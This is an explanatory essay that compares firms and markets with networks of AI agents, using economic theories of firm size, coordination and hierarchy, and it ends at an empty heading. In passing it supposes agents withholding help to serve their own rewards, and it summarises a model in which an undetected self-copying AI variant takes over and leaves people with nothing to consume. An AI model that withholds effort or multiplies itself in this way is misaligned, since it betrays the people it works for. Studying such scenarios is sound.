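# Firms and markets as a model for networked AI: what the comparison shows and where it fails

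## What is being compared: firms, markets and networks of AI agents

A company can design an aircraft that none of its engineers could design alone. When Boeing developed the 747 in the 1960s, Joe Sutter led a design team of 4,500 people, according to Air & Space's *The "Father of the 747"*. The economist Benjamin Jones points out in Kellogg Insight's *The Science Behind the Growing Importance of Collaboration* (2017) that two men designed and flew an aircraft in 1903, whereas dozens of specialists work on just the engines of a Boeing 787. There is far more to know about aircraft now, but one person can still learn only about as much as before.

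Researchers have long inferred from cases like this that if people in firms and markets achieve things no single person could, many cooperating programs might achieve things no single program could. Very high intelligence might then come from a network instead of from one exceptional machine. Today these programs are mostly AI agents. An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to take a series of actions towards a goal, for instance editing a piece of software, running it and fixing whatever breaks. Several agents working on one shared task form an agent team. Networked intelligence, a wider term, means problem-solving ability that comes from many linked people, programs or AI agents.

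Aircraft design is a favourable case, though, because thousands of people can work on wings, engines and hydraulics at the same time. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry on a reference site about AI safety, also uses Boeing as an example and contrasts it with the board game Go. In 2010, a company the size of Microsoft could have picked out its strongest Go player, but would probably not have played much above that employee's level, since a Go move depends on the whole board at once. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, makes the same distinction: corporations far outdo individuals on work that splits into many pieces one person can handle, but no number of people will program an operating system in one minute. The 747 project contained both sorts of task. Sutter credits the decision to build it to the vision of Pan Am's chairman, Juan Trippe, and Boeing's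 president, Bill Allen, and thinks that people who studied the question exhaustively would have turned the project down.

### Firms, markets and scale

A firm is an organisation that directs work by authority and agreed roles instead of buying each task at a market price. A manager at Boeing, for example, assigns an engineer to the landing gear without taking bids for the job. In a market, independent buyers and sellers settle who does what by agreeing on prices, as when an airline compares offers from competing manufacturers.

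Both arrangements have costs. Transaction cost is the cost of finding, agreeing and enforcing an exchange in a market, including haggling, legal fees and late deliveries. Ronald Coase used it to explain why firms exist. Coordination cost is the time and messages needed to fit several members' work together, plus the errors made in doing so. Prices can save some of that effort because, as Friedrich Hayek argued, they let people act on knowledge they do not have themselves.

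An organisation has economies of scale if its cost per unit falls, or its output per member rises, as it grows. For example, a manufacturer that has paid for a design can spread the cost over a hundred aircraft instead of ten. Diseconomies of scale are the reverse: cost per unit rises, or output per member falls, as when a team doubles in size and each member spends more time in meetings. In *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025) attribute the gains to specialisation, pooled resources and shared costs. They attribute the losses partly to things a firm cannot duplicate, such as a good manager, and partly to the growing number of channels between people. They write that these channels multiply exponentially, which overstates the growth if each pair of people counts as one channel. The number of pairs grows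 roughly with the square of the headcount, from 15 for six people to 66 for twelve.

Collective intelligence is a group's ability to solve problems, measured by how the group performs as a whole. For example, a quiz team's score is a measure of its collective intelligence, but the average of the scores its members would get alone is not. A group does not have to outperform its best member to have collective intelligence.

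*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) presents an economic model of firms staffed by people and AI, in which a group's performance depends on two distinct properties. Competence is how well a member does a task alone. Coordination ability is how well members' output holds up or grows as more of them work together. For example, a brilliant engineer who never reads colleagues' messages is highly competent but has very little coordination ability.

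### Three kinds of AI network

People use "network of AI agents" for at least three arrangements, and each resembles a human organisation in different respects.

In the simplest network, one owner runs many copies of one model. For example, a coding agent might start more instances of itself and give each a piece of the job. This looks like a firm with one boss, and in some ways better than a firm staffed by humans. Every employer faces the principal-agent problem, which is the difficulty of getting someone to act in your interest when they know more than you and have their own aims. Imas and colleagues argue that copies of one model can work toward a common objective, and that a copy can hand over its complete working state, whereas an employee hands over a summary.

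The drawback has the same origin as the advantage. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that a single flaw can recur in every copy, which they say has no parallel in a workforce of people who think independently. The result is correlated errors, which are mistakes that several copies share. Consulting more copies does not correct these errors, and agreement among twelve copies may be no more informative than one copy's answer.

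One owner may instead run different models. *Guided Collaboration in Heterogeneous LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) formally defines such a system as one in which at least two agents use different underlying language models. This is closer to a firm that hires people with different training, and Reid and colleagues list mixed models among the defences against shared blind spots. It is less clear how much protection mixing models provides. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models, in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. For a four-option question, the figure would be a third if errors were independent and spread evenly across the three wrong options.

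When agents act for different owners, their situation is that of a market, or of two firms with a contract between them. *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026) proposes a communication standard for this situation. Its main example has two engineers, Alice and Bob, whose coding agents edit the same files. Alice's agent is fixing a security bug while Bob's agent rearranges the same code to remove duplication, and one may silently overwrite the other's work. Neither agent reports to the other, and neither engineer has authority over both. Inside a firm somebody could decide between them, but separate owners have to agree or have named an arbiter beforehand, and neither can assume that the other's agent is honest or well built. Reid and colleagues distinguish between cases where the owners have accepted common rules, as on a shared trading platform, and cases where their agents meet on the open internet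 with no authority over them.

An agent's owner and the model it runs on can vary independently. In their live demonstrations, Qian and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude to run agents that represented different people. Such agents could overlook the same things even when their aims conflict.

Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of companies and found that, as of mid-2026, few were deliberately building systems of connected agents. Coding was the main exception. Most customer-facing agents had narrow roles and strict guardrails. So companies have the least working experience with the arrangement that most resembles an economy, in which agents belong to many owners and have no common boss.

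### Three claims that can come apart

People who draw conclusions about AI from firms often treat three separate claims as one: that a network can do more than any of its members, that a larger network does better still, and that a network will cooperate with outsiders. Outsiders here are people, firms or AI agents that the network affects but that are not members of it.

In a worked example from Imas and colleagues, programmers produce more per head in a firm of six than alone, but less per head when the firm grows to twelve. Six programmers in one firm produce 5.0 units each, against 3.6 each if they work alone, because they can divide the work. With twelve, output falls to 4.8 units each because the friction of coordinating outweighs the gain from dividing the work more finely. These numbers come from formulas the economists chose for illustration, not from a real firm. The example also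 shows that whether a larger firm is "better" depends on the comparison. One firm of twelve makes 57.2 units in total, nearly twice the output of six, so the total alone suggests that growth is worthwhile, although two separate firms of six would make 59.5.

Go is an example of the opposite combination. A company with more employees tends to have a stronger best player, so it plays better as it grows, but never much better than that one player.

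Neither kind of success determines how a group treats outsiders. Arbital's example is the tobacco companies, which were capable organisations but, in its description, acted psychopathically towards the outside world. Sometimes good cooperation within a group causes the harm. In collusion, parties who should compete cooperate at the expense of outsiders, as when two sellers keep a price-fixing pact.

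Boeing is a less clear case. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Not to Organize In-House Experts* treats the 737 Max 8 disasters, which killed hundreds of people, as a lesson in what happens when a company organises its expertise poorly. If that diagnosis is right, outsiders died because coordination failed inside the firm, and the case is weaker evidence of the firm's attitude to outsiders than it first seems.

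A group can also treat outsiders well without being more capable than its members would be separately. For example, two plumbers who share a van might quote honest prices to strangers but fix only as many pipes together as they would apart.

### What an analogy has to show

The psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds across different sets of elements, whether or not the elements are alike. By this definition, the comparison can hold even though agents are software and employees are people, but anyone who makes it has to show that the same relations hold in both.

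A long list of similarities is not enough to justify an argument by analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as", applied to swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", applied to line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect congruent line segments to do the same.

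The entry then gives a better test, from the philosopher Paul Bartha. In the familiar case, there must be a clear connection between the shared features and the result one wants to carry over. There must also be reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the new case, with no critical difference that would prevent it. For firms and AI, this means that whatever produces the result in firms must also be present in the AI system.

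Boeing was able to build the 747 partly because people worked on many components at once and partly because those people knew different things. Copies of one model can also work in parallel, but they start out knowing the same things. Their owner can offset this somewhat by giving them different instructions and documents. An argument that relies on Boeing's specialists therefore supports conclusions about mixed teams better than conclusions about teams of identical copies.

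Imas and colleagues give three reasons why human organisations stop gaining from growth: people have limited attention and memory, knowledge is lost when one person passes work to another, and people put their own careers ahead of the common aim. Pessimists who infer that agent teams must stop gaining from growth too also need to show that agents have these limits, or others with the same effect.

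The analogy looks weakest on conduct towards outsiders, because much of what restrains a firm acts on the people in it. Arbital notes that an executive can personally face legal penalties or public disgrace. Reid and colleagues observe that dismissal and liability do not deter an agent, whose identity is transient. Victims can still sue the owner, but that restrains the agent only through whatever the owner builds into it. Xian and colleagues point out that incentives in a company come from contracts and the balance of risk and reward, while those in an agent system come from a reward function, the scoring rule that designers specify. This is one of several reasons they conclude that engineers cannot simply copy the structure of a human organisation.

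If an analogy passes the test, it is worth investigating, but passing justifies little more than that. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory. He suggested that pointed metal would attract lightning, as it did electricity, and called for an experiment to find out.

Researchers can study networks of agents in several ways, each suited to a different part of the problem. Economists can use theory to work out which factors make a firm gain or lose from being larger, and what would follow if AI agents had more or less of those factors, but not how much AI agents actually have. In the model by Imas and colleagues, output per worker keeps rising with firm size once coordination ability passes a threshold, and they say that whether and when AI will cross that threshold is an empirical question.

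An experiment can partly answer that. A researcher gives the same task to one agent, then to six, then to twelve, keeps the model and the total computing budget fixed, and compares the results. But the conditions are artificial, since the tasks are short and there is often nobody outside the team whom the agents could help or harm. Companies and large agent runs can be observed doing real work that affects outsiders, but many things change at once. If a thousand agents solve a problem that one agent could not, they may have succeeded because they cooperated, or simply because they used a thousand times as much computing. Only a run in which a single agent had the same total budget could show which explanation is right.

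## Economic theory: how firms and markets process information

Economists studied what groups gain and lose by growing long before AI agents existed. In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) asked why there is any organisation if prices can coordinate production. Economists at the time described the economy as a system that prices coordinate. If workers become more valuable in one industry than in another, wages there rise and people move. This description left out what happens inside a company, where someone who changes departments usually does so because a manager told them to.

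Coase argues that firms exist because they reduce transaction costs. An employer replaces many market contracts with one, in which a worker agrees to follow instructions within certain limits in return for pay. This helps most when the buyer cannot foresee what they will need. A company that hires an engineer in January does not know which part will crack in June, so the contract leaves the details open and a manager fills them in later. Bolts are easier to buy on the market because the buyer can specify nearly everything in advance.

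That raises the opposite question of why one giant firm does not do everything. Suppose each outside purchase costs a furniture maker £15 in searching and haggling, on top of the price. The first few tasks it brings in-house take little management time, but the manager's day fills up, and the twentieth task costs £15 to organise, so the firm should stop growing there. Coase thought organising costs rise with size partly because managers make more mistakes about where people and materials would be most useful. These costs rise faster if the tasks are far apart or unlike each other, or if prices change often.

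Coase rejected the idea that firms exist because specialists need a boss to coordinate their work, since prices can do that too. By this reasoning, a network of specialised AI agents could be either a firm or a market in which the agents buy each other's services.

It is also hard to predict from Coase's theory whether cheaper communication makes firms larger or smaller. Coase expected the telephone to make firms larger by making distant work easier to manage, but added in a footnote that it would make them smaller if it reduced the cost of using markets more than the cost of managing. AI agents can exchange messages very cheaply, which helps with both supervising and bargaining. The theory is therefore compatible with either a few very large AI firms or many very small ones.

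A firm's growth does not prove that it works well. Coase quotes the economist Frank Knight, who pointed out that the chance of monopoly profits gives firms a powerful incentive to keep expanding. A firm that grows for this reason may be no more capable than before, while its customers pay higher prices.

### Knowledge that no planner has

Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) argues against central planning. The facts needed to find the best use of a country's resources are scattered among millions of people. If one mind had them all, the problem would be a matter of pure logic. A shipper makes a living from knowing which steamers are about to leave half empty, and an estate agent from knowing about opportunities that may be gone in a week. A planner cannot get this knowledge from statistics, which lump together things that differ in location and quality.

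In Hayek's main example, a source of tin disappears or somebody finds a valuable new use for it. Either way the price rises, so tin users use less of it. Some switch to substitutes, which then become scarcer, and people who use the substitutes adjust in turn. Almost none of these people know what caused the price of tin to rise. Hayek compared prices to a telecommunications system in which each producer only has to watch a few dials.

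Hayek's account of prices is one of the strongest arguments that a network can solve a problem without an intelligent centre. He describes tens of thousands of people responding sensibly to an event that only a handful know about. He conceded that their adjustments are never perfect and that they work less well when prices are rigid.

Later economists tried to make Hayek's claim exact by asking how much information people must exchange to reach an efficient allocation. *Organization Structure* (Marschak, 2006) surveys this work. For some classes of economies, certain price systems need as few message variables as any comparable alternative, even if the process must also settle down by itself. But in other versions, where people adjust trades as well as prices, keeping the process stable requires so many extra variables that prices may lose their advantage. So the claim holds for some markets,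 but there is no general proof that coordinating through prices requires the least communication.

Prices also leave out harms that neither the buyer nor the seller pays for. If a new smelter replaces the missing tin and pollutes a river, it harms people downstream who take no part in the tin market. That harm does not affect the price of tin unless a court or a tax makes the smelter pay for it.

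### Limited attention and the theory of teams

Herbert Simon, a Nobel prize-winning economist and a founder of AI research, started from the fact that no one can attend to everything that matters for a large organisation's decisions. A hierarchy is one solution, because each member attends to a small part and superiors see only summaries. In a 1971 essay, Simon added that a department saves other people's attention only if it takes in more information than it sends out. A department that condenses two hundred reports into two pages helps the board, but forwarding all two hundred with comments would leave the board worse off.

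Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner's theory of teams, set out in a 1972 book, gives a precise form to questions like what should go into the two pages. Each member of a team observes part of the situation and chooses an action, and all of them want the same result. The theory can be used to find the best rule for each member to follow, given what that member knows, and then to calculate how much the team would gain if somebody knew more.

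Thomas Marschak's survey gives a general payoff formula for which the best rules are easy to find. It can be applied to two factories that share a power supply. Let e₁ and e₂ be how far demand at each factory is above or below normal, and let a₁ and a₂ be how much each manager raises or lowers output. Suppose the company's payoff is:

2a₁e₁ + 2a₂e₂ − a₁² − a₂² − a₁a₂

The first two terms reward managers for matching output to demand. The squared terms are the cost of changing output, and the last term is an extra cost if both factories expand at once. In this model, deviations in demand at the two factories are unrelated, and each has a mean of zero and a variance of one.

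If the managers never talk, each should match local demand, and the payoff averages 2. If the first manager tells the second about demand at the first factory, the average rises to 2.33. The second manager can now cut back when the first factory is busy and, knowing this, the first manager can respond more strongly to local demand. If both managers share what they know, the average is 2.67. Each message therefore adds a third of a unit to the average payoff, and the managers should not send one if the time it takes them is worth more than that.

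Without the shared power supply, the a₁a₂ term disappears and the messages have no value, however capable the managers are. Communication is valuable here because the tasks interact. Companies can also send fewer messages through management by exception, in which a manager hears about a local figure only if it is unusual. The mathematics gets much harder with other payoff formulas, so these results are more useful for understanding which factors matter than for deciding who should attend which meeting in a real company.

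Team theory assumes that members are completely loyal. Thomas Marschak compares such members to well-programmed robots, so the theory is unusually easy to apply to AI agents with a common aim. But loyal members pursue only what the payoff formula includes. If the factories' smoke harms the neighbours and the formula omits that harm, the best rule for the team does not account for it, and more communication between the managers will not help the neighbours.

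### Adding numbers in parallel

*The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing* (Radner, 1993) represents managers as processors that can handle only a limited amount of information at a time, unlike the factory managers, who could work out their best response instantly. An organisation is efficient in this model if reaching a decision sooner would require more processors, and using fewer processors would lengthen the delay.

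A typical job is to add up sales figures from many branches, or to pick the best of many projects. These jobs are easy to divide because adding subtotals or comparing regional winners gives the same answer however the items are grouped. In the model described in *The Hierarchical Organization of Management in the Firm* (Cukrowski, 1995), a processor can read one number and add it to a running total in each cycle. The first number also takes a cycle, because the processor adds it to zero. Sending a subtotal takes no time, but the recipient needs a cycle to read and add it.

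Schulte and Grüner (2003), in *Speed and Quality of Collective Decision Making, I*, give the delay for Radner's fastest arrangement:

delay = N/P + log₂(P)

N is the number of items and P is the number of processors. This version of the formula requires P to be a power of two and N to be a multiple of P. The first term is the time each processor takes to add up its own share. The second is the number of rounds needed to merge the subtotals in pairs, since each round halves the number of subtotals.

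One processor needs 40 cycles to add 40 numbers. Eight processors can each add five numbers in five cycles, leaving eight subtotals. In the sixth cycle, four of the processors each add a neighbour's subtotal to their own. Two do the same in the seventh cycle, and one in the eighth. This matches the formula, 5 + 3 = 8.

| Processors | Delay in cycles | Total additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 |
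| 2 | 21 | 41 |
| 4 | 12 | 43 |
| 8 | 8 | 47 |

Eight processors finish only five times as fast as one, and they do more work in total. Van Zandt (1994), in *Hierarchical computation of the resource allocation problem*, notes that every message in Radner's model takes an extra cycle of processing, which accounts for the seven extra additions. Eventually, adding processors saves no more time. Adding 64 numbers takes seven cycles with either 32 or 64 processors. Computer scientists call the general version of this point Amdahl's law: whatever part of a job cannot be done in parallel limits the gain from adding processors.

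When the job grows in proportion to the organisation, the time needed rises slowly. Eight processors can add 40 numbers in eight cycles, and 16 processors can add 80 in nine. At 1,024 times the original scale, 8,192 processors add 40,960 numbers in 18 cycles. This still counts as decreasing returns, because the larger organisation takes longer with the same number of items per processor. But if people and firms faced no worse problem than this, companies could grow a thousandfold with little difficulty.

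In the fastest organisation, all eight processors, including the one at the top, start by adding raw numbers. The top one later receives subtotals from three direct subordinates of different ranks, the lowest of which has nobody below it. According to Cukrowski, Radner observed that AT&T called such an arrangement "skip-level reporting", but that it did not seem to be widespread. A design that looks more like a company has eight clerks and a boss who only combines their subtotals. It uses one more person and takes 13 cycles.

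Real managers also make mistakes. Schulte and Grüner studied managers who choose the best of many options by comparing two at a time, and who sometimes discard the better one. Radner's design was both more accurate and faster than two more regular hierarchies. Dividing the work reduces the number of comparisons an option may have to survive. If one manager compares 40 options, the first one considered must survive 39 comparisons to be chosen. With eight managers, no option goes through more than seven. If each comparison is right 95% of the time, the best option has a 14% chance of surviving 39 comparisons and a 70% chance of surviving seven.

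But this calculation assumes that mistakes are independent. If all eight managers are copies of an AI model that consistently overrates a certain kind of bad project, the best project will lose to any project of that kind it meets, at any level of the hierarchy.

### Decisions that arrive too late

Ten extra cycles may matter a lot if conditions change in the meantime. Van Zandt examined a company that repeatedly divides a resource among its shops while their needs keep changing. All processors in the model share one memory, so communication takes no time or effort, and the only constraint is the time needed for calculations.

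If the head office of a company with 1,024 shops calculates every allocation itself, Van Zandt's formulas give a delay of 14 periods, so each shop's allocation reflects its needs 14 periods earlier. The company could instead create 32 divisions with 32 shops each. The head office would divide the resource among the divisions, and each division would divide its share among its shops. A division needs only nine periods, so its decisions use more recent information. The head office's information would be 18 periods old, because the office has to wait for the divisions' figures. Total calculation rises by only about 4%.

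In this model, the cost per shop eventually rises with the number of shops under either structure, even if managers work for free. The company can delay this by adding more levels. If managers cost nothing, it can keep adding levels forever and has no maximum size, although the decisions at the top become less and less valuable. If managers cost anything, there is a best size, which is smaller when conditions change quickly. An AI agent's "wage" is low but not zero, because it needs electricity and chips.

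Van Zandt and Radner (1999) later reached a less pessimistic conclusion in *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*. They found that delay does not inevitably lead to decreasing returns, because large organisations can pool different risks, share information and its cost, and change their decision rules as they grow. Decreasing returns are more likely when an organisation has plenty of data but cannot process it fast enough than when data is expensive to collect. Many agent teams are probably in the first situation, since agents can copy documents far more easily than they can read them.

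### Specialists and hard problems

Radner's processors are interchangeable, whereas people in companies usually know different things. In *The Firm as a Communication Network* (1994), Patrick Bolton and Mathias Dewatripont studied organisations whose members get faster at processing a type of information the more often they handle it. Specialising saves time, but the specialists then have to tell each other what they found.

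Suppose a company receives four types of report every day. A generalist needs two hours for each, or eight hours in total. Four specialists need only one hour each, but one of them must also read summaries from the other three. If each summary takes half an hour to read, the total is five and a half hours and specialising saves labour. If each takes an hour and a half, the total is eight and a half hours and the generalist would use less labour.

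The company may still prefer the specialists if reports arrive quickly. With half-hour summaries, the busiest specialist spends two and a half hours on one day's batch, so the team could handle about three such batches in an eight-hour day, while the generalist could handle one. Van Zandt notes that Bolton and Dewatripont emphasise this flow of work, and that it can favour more regular hierarchies than Radner's one-off problem does.

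Luis Garicano's *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000) explains a different kind of specialisation, in which workers deal with common problems and pass hard ones up to someone who knows more. This saves the expert's time and spares everybody else from learning things they rarely need. If F is the share of problems that workers can solve, and h is the fraction of a manager's working time that each question takes, one manager can support this many workers:

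1 / (h(1 − F))

If each worker faces one problem a day and solves 90% of them (F = 0.9), a hundred workers pass up ten questions a day. If each question takes a tenth of the manager's day (h = 0.1), the manager is fully occupied, which matches the formula's result of 100 workers per manager. The manager can support 200 if either the workers learn to solve 95% of their problems or each question takes half as long.

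Another level works the same way. If the manager solves eight of the ten questions and an expert spends a tenth of a day on each of the other two, one expert can support five managers and 500 workers, so very rare knowledge can be useful to a large group. This arrangement describes a hospital consultant's work well. It is also an attractive design for a team in which a cheap AI model does routine work and an expensive one handles the exceptions.

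The design does not suit a team of identical copies with the same information. It also depends on workers recognising which problems they cannot solve, because the expert never sees a question that a worker has confidently answered wrongly.

### Why growth stops

Large hierarchies have to send instructions down as well as information up. In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967), Oliver Williamson argued that managers lose some control at each level, and that these losses accumulate. If 90% of an instruction survives each handoff, 81% survives two and 59% survives five. The 90% is illustrative, but losses of any size compound in this way unless someone notices and corrects them.

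The damage depends on how many people each manager supervises. If each manager has seven subordinates, an instruction reaches 343 people after three handoffs and 16,807 after five. The workforce becomes 49 times as large, while the share of the instruction that survives falls from 73% to 59%. Such losses could plausibly outweigh the remaining benefits of growth, but they build up gradually. A company can also reduce the number of levels by giving each manager more subordinates, although managers' time limits how many they can supervise, as in Garicano's model.

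Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) analyzes a problem that would exist even if every instruction arrived intact. When people share the proceeds of joint work and nobody can tell who contributed what, each has a reason to do less. Suppose that effort e adds e to a team's output and is as burdensome to the person making it as losing e²/2 of output. Someone who works alone and keeps everything chooses an effort of 1. In a team of ten that shares its output equally, each member receives only a tenth of what they add, so each chooses an effort of 0.1, and the ten together produce only as much as one person working alone.

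Holmström showed that, under broad conditions, no way of dividing the whole output among the members, equal or not, gives all of them the right incentive. One remedy is to bring in someone who does none of the work but keeps the output if the team misses its target. In the example, each of the ten members might receive 1 if total output reaches 10 and nothing if it falls short. Each member then gains by making a full effort if the other nine do, but is better off giving up if the others give up.

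Fred Brooks saw a more practical obstacle while managing development of IBM's OS/360 operating system. *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) is best known for the observation that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers have to learn about the project from people already busy with it, and somebody has to divide up the work again. The number of possible links between people also grows. A group of n people has n(n − 1)/2 of them, or 1,225 among 50 programmers.

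Most of these links are unnecessary if the work divides well. Suppose the 50 programmers form five groups of ten, and only the group leaders talk to people outside their own group. That leaves 235 links. But a message between ordinary members of different groups now takes three handoffs, and if 90% of it survives each handoff, only 73% arrives. It is therefore hard for an organisation to have both fewer links, which would ease Brooks's problem, and shorter chains, which would ease Williamson's.

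### Which limits depend on people

A simple way to sort these limits is to remove the human traits from each model and see what is left.

The ten team members in Holmström's problem hold back out of self-interest, because each does all of their own extra work while colleagues get most of the benefit. Copies of one AI model would have no reason to hold back if they pursued a common aim, as Imas and colleagues suppose they can. Whether they do depends on how their developers trained them. If developers reward each agent for its own results, it may benefit from withholding help, and agents that work for different owners have conflicting interests from the start.

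The delay in Radner's model would arise with AI agents as well as with accountants, because two subtotals have to exist before anyone can add them together. Faster processors shorten each cycle but do not change how many cycles are necessary. Schulte and Grüner remark that earlier models of this kind already treated people more or less as machines that carry out a program. AI agents managing the factories that share a power supply would also face the same problem as human managers, since each would have to know something about the other factory to make the best decision.

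Williamson's loss of control occurs partly because people misremember instructions and partly because they sometimes bend them to suit themselves. An AI agent that hands over its complete working state loses no information in principle, but the recipient then has to read it all. If seven of Radner's eight processors forwarded their raw numbers to the top one instead of their subtotals, the top one would need 40 cycles to add everything up, the same as if it had no help. Simon's condition applies here too. Agents can pass on everything and lose much of the time they saved by dividing the work, or they can summarise and risk leaving out something important.

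Hayek's argument also depends partly on facts about people. Some local knowledge stays local because people can't put it into words or would rather keep it to themselves. An owner of many AI agents may be able to avoid both problems, but events would still happen in different places, and things would still change while reports were on their way to the centre. Brooks's count of the pairs who may need to communicate is arithmetic, so it applies to any group. The months he allows for training a newcomer apply only to people, because a new copy of a model starts with the same general skills as the others and only needs to catch up on the project.

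Another human limit is that a company cannot make a manager think eight times as fast by paying eight times as much. It has to hire eight managers and coordinate their work. Cukrowski modelled a firm that chooses how to distribute its equipment and staff among computing centres, and showed that splitting the work can be worthwhile only if there are decreasing returns to concentrating these resources in one centre. If eight times the resources made a single processor eight times as fast, it would add the 40 numbers in the time of five ordinary cycles, while eight separate processors need eight cycles.

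The owner of an AI system has some choice between spending a budget on more agents and spending it on a larger model, faster chips or more thinking time for one agent. Human firms had to become networks because their members could not be scaled up in these ways, so their success is weak evidence that a network is the better investment when members can be scaled up.

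## Economic models of firms staffed by AI

In the model by Imas and colleagues at Google DeepMind, making AI agents better at their own work raises output per worker by the same proportion at every firm size, so firms become more productive but not larger. Making agents better at working with others helps large firms most, so the best size for a firm grows.

Slightly rearranged, their illustrative formula for output per worker is:

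L × e^(1.75m/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(y−1)

L is the firm's competence, m is the number of workers and y is their average coordination ability. The middle factor is the gain from dividing up the work, which rises quickly while the firm is small and then levels off. The last factor combines the gain from building on colleagues' work with the loss of attention from keeping up with it. If y is below 1, the loss is bigger than the gain, and the gap widens as the firm grows.

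An extra worker raises the middle factor by a proportion of roughly 1.75/(1+m)² and lowers the last one by roughly (1−y)/(1+m). Output per worker peaks where these are equal:

best size = 1.75/(1−y) − 1

People with a coordination ability of 0.75 do best in firms of six. At 0.97, the best size is about 57. If people at 0.75 formed a firm of 57, each would produce about as much as they would alone. When coordination ability is 1 or higher, there is no best size, because output per worker keeps rising as the firm grows. At exactly 1, output per worker approaches a limit of about 5.75 times competence, and above 1 it rises without limit.

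Just below that threshold, firms get much larger without getting much more productive. Raising y from 0.97 to 0.99 triples the best firm size, from 57 to 174, but adds only 9% to output per worker. If AI firms suddenly became much larger, that alone would not show that each agent was producing much more.

### Mixed skills

Coders in the example have a skill of 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers have the reverse. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its average coding and writing skills, an average that one low value pulls down sharply. For a coder alone it is 2/(1/9 + 1/1), or 1.8. A firm with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at each skill, so its competence is also 5. In a firm of six, replacing half the coders with writers raises output per worker from 5.0 to 13.8, although no worker's skills have improved. Imas and colleagues call this mosaic intelligence.

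The size of this gain depends on the choice of average. With an ordinary average, a lone coder would already have a competence of 5, and hiring writers would add nothing. The harmonic mean suits a software product that needs both working code and a readable manual, but is less suitable for work where strength in one skill can make up for weakness in another.

The example also includes coordinators, who have a skill of only 1 at both tasks but a coordination ability of 0.97. A coordinator working alone produces about 2.3 units, less than anyone else. But adding one to a firm of three coders and three writers raises its output from 82.7 to 91.0 units. Testing people individually would rank coordinators last and leave out most of their value.

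Copies of one AI model cannot form a mosaic, because averaging identical skills gives the same skills. The formal model has only one type of AI, so it leaves out an owner who combines a coding model with a writing model. This omission probably makes the results look better for human workers.

### Cheap copies

In an all-coder firm, each coder earns 1.49, about six times the 0.25 they would get by not working. They earn this much because buyers want more than six coders can produce, and nobody can create a seventh. AI workers cannot earn such a premium because anyone can run another copy for the price of computing, which the model sets at 1, and competition pushes the price of AI output down to its cost.

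Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs (2025), in *Transformative AI and Firms*, describe this as turning scarce talent into an input with a high fixed cost and little or no cost per extra unit. That is true of copying a model's files, but not of running the copies. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect AI agents to have less pricing power than human agents, such as estate agents, partly because copying software costs almost nothing. They add that if an agent does better with more computing power, its price could still rise with the stakes. For instance, two companies in a lawsuit might each keep buying more computing power to outdo the other.

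The ease of copying AI could also harm people. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a model by Ely and Szentes in which AI can make either goods for people or more copies of itself. If nobody can reliably distinguish ordinary machines from a variant that multiplies faster, the variant takes over. Eventually AI makes only more AI, so the AI economy grows while people have nothing to consume. This outcome depends on the strong assumption that buyers fail to recognise the variant.

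### Four kinds of AI

Imas and colleagues place AI in an economy with six coders, six writers and two coordinators. One market can absorb almost unlimited output, while a niche market can absorb at most 200 units. They compare four kinds of AI. The simplest, "minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence), matches what the average person in this economy can do alone. In the table, "specialists" means coders and writers.

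| Kind of AI | Skill at each task | Coordination ability | AI firms in the large market | Specialists' pay | Coordinators' pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | – | 4.15 | 2.41 |
| Minimal AGI | 1.69 | 0.78 | About 7 copies each | 2.90 | 1.30 |
| Supercompetent | 12 | 0.78 | About 7 copies each | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Supercooperative | 1.69 | 1.60 | One giant firm | 0.41 | 0.25; about half employed |
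| Superintelligent | 12 | 1.05 | One giant firm | 0.27 | None employed |

With minimal AGI, everybody keeps their job. An AI copy produces 4.9 units, far less than the 13.8 that each specialist produces in a mixed human team. But AI adds so much supply that the price of output in the large market falls by a third, and wages fall with it. AI can therefore lower workers' pay even when they are much more productive than it is.

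Supercompetent AI is better than every person at both tasks. Each copy now produces 35 units, but AI firms still have about seven copies, because their coordination ability has not changed. The two coordinators join AI firms, where even a small improvement in teamwork is now worth a lot, and they earn more than the specialists, who work in human teams in the niche market.

Supercooperative AI is no more skilled than minimal AGI, but its copies work together extremely well. At a coordination ability of 1.60, a very large firm can double its output while raising its costs by only about 54%, so one giant firm can undercut any group of smaller ones. The niche market is too small for an AI firm to reach that scale, and all twelve specialists find work there. AI now coordinates better than the coordinators do, so about half of their labour goes unused.

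Superintelligent AI is better than every person at everything. One giant firm again supplies the large market, but at a coordination ability of 1.05 its size gives it less of an advantage, because doubling output raises costs by about 94%. Specialists still have jobs in the niche market, but they earn barely more than the 0.25 they could get without working. Imas and colleagues limit this result to AI that has only just reached superintelligence, and do not work out what happens to jobs as AI improves further.

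Many of these jobs survive because people in the example will work for a quarter of what it costs to run one AI copy. Imas and colleagues also consider a variation in which people will work only if they are paid as much as a copy costs to run. If AI then gradually becomes more skilled, a firm that employs both people and AI replaces its specialists little by little. If AI instead becomes better at coordinating, all-human firms survive until AI firms can undercut them, and then all twelve specialists lose their jobs at once. This happens at a coordination ability of about 0.85, when the best AI firm has only 11 copies, so sudden unemployment does not require a giant firm.

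Past the threshold, better coordination makes firms larger only until output per copy starts growing faster than sales. After that, the giant firm needs fewer copies to meet demand, so it shrinks.

### What the results assume

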